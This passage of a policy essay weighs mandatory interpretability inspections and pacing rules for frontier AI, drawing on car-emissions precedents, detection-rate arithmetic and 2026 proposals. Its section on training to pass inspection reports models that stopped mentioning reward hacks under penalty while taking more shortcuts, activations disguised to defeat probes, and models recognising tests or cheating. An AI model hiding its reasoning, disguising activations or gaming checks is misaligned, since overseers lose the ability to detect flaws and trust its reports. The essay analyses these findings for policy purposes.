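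The 1970 act required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, the emission-control makers' trade association, says lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not exist. According to Resilience, Ford told Congress that with current technology it could not keep producing cars after January 1, 1975. Congress passed the limits anyway, with a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke them.

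The act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for a year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings that the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, refused a suspension in 1972. After a court told him to reconsider, he granted one in 1973 but set interim limits, which were stricter in California. *Time* reported that the chairman of General Motors said he was "dismayed" even by these.

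Congress and the EPA granted further delays, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable. The EPA's *Milestones* lists the original limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit | Interim limit for 1975 | Limit after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 3.4 by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 by 1981 |

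So industry reached two of the targets five or six years late, and Congress relaxed the third. But most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year. By 1981 most had a more advanced type that removed all three pollutants, with a sensor and a small computer to keep the air-fuel mixture within the narrow range the converter needed.

### Why it worked, and whether AI is similar

**The emissions target was measurable.** A laboratory could run a car on rollers, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants. Interpretability has no equivalent test, because its leading benchmarks give conflicting results about which methods work.

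Car safety shows what can happen without an objective test. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emissions rules with an attempt from the same period to force carmakers to develop automatic crash protection, and argues that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects the result. The safety regulator wanted automatic protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973. In 1972 a federal court accepted that the regulator could force new technology, but sent the rule back because the regulator had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same result. After many more disputes, front airbags became compulsory in all new cars from the 1998 model year, about 25 years late. A duty to pass an interpretability inspection could be challenged on the same grounds today.

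**Engineers knew what was wrong with early catalytic converters.** Lead in petrol ruined them, so the EPA made petrol stations sell unleaded. Under rules from 1974, new cars with converters had to use it, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Interpretability also has crude working tools, such as probes and activation-to-text methods, but nobody knows of a single change that would make them reliable.

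**Other companies could profit from solving the problem.** Corning and Engelhard helped develop the catalytic converter and stood to sell millions of them. Goodfire and Transluce could play a similar role in AI. However, Goodfire can't study a closed model without its developer's permission, whereas Engelhard could buy a Ford and test a converter on it.

**The EPA could check the industry's claims.** When American carmakers told the agency that they could not meet the 1975 emissions limits, Honda already had an engine that met them without a catalytic converter. If frontier developers told a regulator that inspection was impossible, few people outside those companies would know enough to contradict them.

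**The threat was credible** because no carmaker, foreign or American, could legally sell a car that failed. A government could block the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor, but it could not stop people from downloading an uninspected open-weight model from abroad. Officials who feared losing a lead over China would also face pressure to grant extensions.

The Clean Air Act also differed from an inspection mandate in that it limited pollution but left the method open, so Honda could comply without a converter. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes how carmakers began to rethink combustion itself as well as exhaust treatment. An equivalent AI rule would forbid dangerous deception and let developers choose how to prevent it, whereas a rule that required interpretability would be closer to a law that required converters.

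Supporters can answer that inspecting an AI model is also how a regulator would measure deception. Deception can't be measured directly like a physical quantity, and a model's behaviour is becoming a less reliable guide to it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents for its October 2026 model, Mowshowitz notes that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did. Compulsory inspection would also keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

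This is a good argument for requiring companies to inspect their models, but the car precedents give little support for setting a pass mark. Of the five conditions, only the existence of outside suppliers clearly holds in AI, and those suppliers depend on the developers for access to the models.

### What a pass or a failure would mean

Suppose a regulator inspects 1,000 models, of which 20 have a dangerous hidden flaw. Its scan catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 18 flawed models and 49 sound ones, 67 in all, and passes two flawed ones. Only 27% of the flagged models are flawed:

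P(flawed | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 49 times as many sound models as flawed ones. The scan is still useful because it reduces the share of flawed models from one in 50 to about one in 470 among those that pass.

No current tool is known to perform as well as the 90% scan. In the auditing game with the activation-to-text tool, the auditor succeeded at most 15% of the time without access to the training data. The table compares the 90% scan with one that catches 15%, assuming both have the same false alarm rate.

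| Result for 1,000 models | Scan that catches 90% | Scan that catches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged | 18 | 3 |
| Sound models flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Flawed models passed | 2 | 17 |
| Share of flagged models that are flawed | 27% | 6% |
| Share of passed models that are flawed | 0.2% | 1.8% |

With the weaker scan, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw only from 2% to 1.8%, but the public might think it means more than that. Hospitals and ministries could trust a model because it has a certificate, even though the government learned almost nothing about it from the scan, and the developer could cite the certificate in court after an accident. This false assurance is probably a bigger danger than the wasted effort.

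A flag should therefore lead to a closer examination instead of an automatic ban. If a second scan with the same accuracy examined the 67 flagged models, it would flag about 16 of the flawed ones and only two or three of the sound ones. That assumes the two scans make unrelated mistakes, but two tools that read the same activations may well be wrong about the same models.

A regulator would also see far fewer than 1,000 frontier models. If five companies each released six models a year and 2% were flawed, it would take about 33 years to accumulate 20 flawed models. The regulator could not learn the scan's accuracy from real releases, so it would have to test the scan on planted flaws, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

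### Training a model to pass

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to beat the scan. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer can make small adjustments and submit it again. If the attempts are independent and the adjustments don't remove the flaw, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Developers can do this without meaning to. A model trained by trial and error to earn a high score sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

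Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that open discussion of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the beginning.

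According to the report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. OpenAI researchers had reported the same pattern in 2025, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one run.

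An inspection would read a model's activations, which may be harder to disguise than its words but can still be disguised. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues searched for ways to make a model obey harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. Against one kind of probe, they could often cut the share of harmful cases it caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with 90% of the requests. On a harder task, writing database code, disguising the activations made the model perform worse. A company under pressure to pass an inspection would not need to search so deliberately, because ordinary training that rewarded passing would also select for such disguises.

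In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that program, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Google avoids training models directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but does use what they find to repair faulty training tasks. An inspection law could make the same distinction. A developer that found a flaw would look for its cause, such as bad training examples, remove it, retrain the model and have it checked with a method the developer had not used before. The law could also limit the number of attempts, require publication of how many each model had needed,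 and give inspectors some earlier versions of the model so they could see whether a worrying sign had faded gradually or disappeared just before the inspection.

Developers can sometimes reduce the bad behaviour itself. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Because such tests measure what models do, a model would not score better just by staying silent, though it still might by recognising the test.

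### Who would pay

An inspection costs roughly the same whether the developer is large or small. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.1% for one with revenue of $20 billion. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls compulsory audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier.

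A size threshold can spare most small firms. Anthropic proposes a computing threshold and would also limit the rules to developers that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would still cover a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything.

An inspection requirement would give companies with large interpretability teams an advantage, even over rivals of the same size. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already built tools for their own models, and their staff would probably help write the standard. When Amodei proposed a different kind of compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation would be more plausible if a rule required the kind of research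 Anthropic is best known for.

A public inspection service would reduce both problems because every developer could use the same tools and inspectors. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessor might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Specialists would be the scarcest resource. If 30 releases a year each occupied five specialists for two months, inspection would take 25 full-time staff, between an eighth and a quarter of the estimated full-time workforce in reverse engineering. A rule meant to speed up research could therefore initially move researchers from that work into routine checks. AI agents could take over much of the checking, but people would still have to verify their conclusions.

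### The move toward mandatory testing in 2026

The main American proposals on frontier AI in 2025 were for companies to disclose their practices, but by mid-2026 two leading developers were asking for compulsory tests. On June 2 OpenAI published a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

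Eight days later, Amodei went further in an essay published by Anthropic. He wrote that disclosure had been the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had ended that uncertainty. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted a regulator like the one for aviation, with the power to block or reverse a release.

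His tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. They measure what a model can do and whether people can control it. Neither company's plan requires inspecting models' internals. That fits Amodei's own reasoning, since a government can describe a test of whether a model can break into a network but still can't describe a reliable scan for deception.

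Interpretability could enter these plans through the evaluation of loss of control, which both would require of companies but which Khan observes has no accepted measurement. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, so an assessor might reasonably ask to see its activations. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act when an evaluator lacked enough time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation". An agency could interpret "access" to include the model's internals, though a company would probably contest this.

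American practice has not gone as far as the proposals. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising stronger internal controls and monitoring, but the accord was voluntary, as was the process through which Google gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

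### What the European code says

The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The safety chapter of its code of practice gives examples of suitable methods: sets of questions, benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The chapter does not name interpretability. One person involved in the 2025 drafting said that interpretability techniques were not good enough to prescribe and that the code was meant to focus on outcomes.

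The list is not exhaustive, so a company can use interpretability. If inspecting internals became the best available way to assess a risk, the European Commission could argue that the code's "state of the art" standard already required it. Europe may therefore have an informal version of the triggered duty, but without a stated standard or date, companies can't plan for it.

### Writing a better trigger

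A clearer trigger could borrow from California's 1960 law. Each year, a public body such as NIST would run a secret test using planted flaws, like the test a prize would need. The duty to pass inspection would start 18 months after two unrelated tools each find at least 80% of the flaws while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the sound models. Until then, large developers would only have to try to pass.

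The test would need to be large, because even with 100 flawed models, a tool with a true detection rate of 80% would usually score between 72% and 88%. One lucky result should therefore not be enough to qualify a tool. Tools should have to requalify every year on newer models, and the duty to inspect should lapse if they fail, because a method that works on today's models may not work on later ones.

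At least one of the tools should come from outside the frontier companies, as the devices that brought California's rule into force came from independent firms. Outside developers could start with open-weight models, but they would need legal access to closed models before anyone could rely on their tools to inspect them.

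## Rules that give interpretability more time

A duty to inspect models that starts only when the tools are ready is of little use if much stronger models are developed first. Some measures therefore delay new models so that interpretability can keep up, rather than adding research. A government could restrict China's access to advanced chips so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, or it could make those companies wait between generations of models.

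### The export-control argument

Amodei made the case for chip controls in 2025. His argument has three steps:

1. Controls on advanced chips hold back Chinese developers, which gives the US and other democracies a lead of one or two years.
2. As American companies approach very powerful AI, they spend part of the lead by slowing down.
3. Interpretability improves during the delay, until an "MRI for AI" essentially works.

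Without controls, he expected the US and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown almost impossible. He also thought a single year could matter a great deal. A year before he wrote, researchers could not trace a language model's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts, and by 2025 they could do both.

### Whether controls have produced the lead

In November 2026 Amodei estimated that American models were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, half the lead he had expected from well-enforced controls. The gap looks even smaller in some comparisons. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. But a single index is weak evidence, and K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, failed every one of the Chrome attacks that the best American models often completed.

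In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that much Chinese progress comes from following American work. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, and the American lead would last longer than its length in months suggests.

It is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the controls, because the US has never enforced them as strictly as the argument assumes. They do seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The median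 estimate was 140,000, more than the 100,000 processors Elon Musk's xAI had when it opened its Memphis data centre that year. The US government has also loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

Amodei now wants Congress to close these gaps. Infocom reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. He supports three bills: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling, because the version introduced in 2025 would require a way to check where exported chips are.

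### Whether anyone has spent a lead

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead of its competitors slows down to work on safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, notes that one cautious developer can do this without anyone else's agreement. However, it gains only as much time as the lead is long, which isn't much in a close race.

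The top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them paused development for a year, its American rivals would overtake it well before a Chinese company did. The US could therefore use its lead over China to slow down only through a rule or agreement that covered all the top American companies.

Anthropic has come closest to deliberately giving up a lead. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Amodei has said that holding back its Mythos models probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay will last at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that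 the company will extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

Neither delay was mainly for interpretability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to prevent misuse, and is using the six weeks to protect its weights from theft and improve the next model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but can keep developing models. Its competitors have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

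The US government has also delayed American models by using export controls, which were designed for foreign rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The delay was too short and unpredictable for anyone to plan research around.

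### The November 2026 proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Three concern risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would directly control the pace of development, though he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The first of these is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a stronger successor without human involvement.

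Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Mathur reports that staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

Under the second principle, a developer could not train or deploy a model that crossed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that an agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and that Amodei does not propose specific values for them.

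A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a link to safeguards, but it gives companies less reason to improve interpretability. The regulator mostly has to check dates, though it must first decide which models are "significantly" better, and a developer could try to avoid the rule through many small upgrades. The wait ends on the same day whatever a company learns, so the rule doesn't reward using the time well. Under a link to safeguards, better evidence of safety would let the company move sooner. If regulators accepted interpretability findings as part of that evidence, companies would have a strong commercial reason to improve the tools.

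The evidence is hard to judge. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of causing great harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. The rule could also take effect too late, because thieves can steal a dangerous method before the company has deployed anything. Westover prefers a fixed delay, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research and development.

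### How much time a wait gains

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 180 days. If a 60-day wait adds its full length to each cycle, the cycle grows by a third, to 240 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by half, to 270 days. Over 1,080 days, the developer would produce four and a half generations with the 60-day wait, or four with the 90-day wait, instead of six.

A wait would rarely add its full length, because the developer could continue with its older model, its human researchers and any training already under way. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days costs the developer:

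delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a new model speeds up research by 25%, *s* is 1.25. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would have taken 72 with the new one, so the wait delays the research by 18 days.

| Rule | Wait | Cycle if the wait adds fully | Delay if the new model speeds research by 25% | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 194 days | 3 days | 7 days |
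| Proposed law, shortest wait | 60 days | 240 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| Proposed law, longest initial wait | 90 days | 270 days | 18 days | 45 days |
| Westover's lag | About 180 days | 360 days | 36 days | 90 days |

The wait therefore has the most effect when AI does most of the research, which is also when supporters of the wait think it is most necessary. That may happen soon. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, though Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

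### Whether interpretability would benefit

Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when people first called for a pause. Models then could not deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers want to explain, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists interpretability as one of his four priorities for that time, along with alignment, testing and better day-to-day operations.

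A wait is most useful if researchers can study the new model during it. A team could easily spend Anthropic's 14 days just preparing its tools for the model. In 60 to 90 days, the team could also use those tools, and the company could fix any problems the team found before the model helped build a successor. Outside researchers would gain nothing from the wait without access to the model, so a law could require companies to give outside evaluators access to its internals from the first day. The law could also let the agency extend the wait if the evaluators had not had enough time.

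Interpretability research needs staff as well as time. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress argue that slowing automated AI research is worthwhile if companies move the freed staff and computing power to other work, including safety. Anthropic has already moved staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, but it has not said how many of them will work on interpretability.

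Delaying stronger models helps interpretability less if the research depends on those models. Fist and Khan describe an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. If AI agents become equally good at interpretability, delaying a stronger model also delays the interpretability research it could do. But Carlsmith argues that the amount of time still matters even if AI does nearly all the safety work.

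Exempting safety research from the wait would help interpretability, because companies could use their newest model for interpretability research before using it to improve capabilities. But the exemption would be hard to enforce, because interpretability tools also help improve products and a company could describe much of its product work as safety research.

Even under generous assumptions, waits would not give interpretability research all the time Amodei thought it needed. Waits of 60 to 90 days over six generations of models would add about 12 to 18 months, but his 2025 forecasts put a reliable scan three to nine years after powerful AI. The extra months could still produce better partial tools if researchers had a sound way to tell which ones worked.

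### Too much delay or too little

The most common objection is that American delay would give China the lead, since the proposed law would bind only American companies. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would cover two or three waits. With cycles of 240 to 270 days, that lead would last 18 months to two years. A 12-month lead would last about twice as long. The US could therefore keep imposing waits for a while, but not indefinitely without an agreement with China or a way to renew its lead.

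Such an agreement may be less hopeless than people assume. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, you reduce the risk by rushing too. If the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so going slowly is probably better. The numbers are illustrative, and the reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary. Trump called it a "hoax" in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

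Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, and that those companies would end up writing them. This is a reasonable worry about the capability thresholds, which an agency would have to negotiate with the few firms that understand them. It is a weaker objection to the wait, which would not affect a start-up until it reached the frontier. If the law copied Anthropic's trial and covered only models that advance the frontier, a company that was catching up would not have to wait, so the rule would tend to narrow the leader's advantage.

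Many people worried about AI safety think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI is six generations away from being impossible to stop, in which case Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total. He also criticises the company for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also called the proposed 60 to 90 days "too fast".

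A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. A pause would give interpretability more time than any of Amodei's proposals, and researchers could keep studying existing models. But companies pay for their interpretability teams by selling AI, so a long pause might shrink those teams unless public money replaced the lost income.

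It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for its own proposals. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of them, but points out that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.
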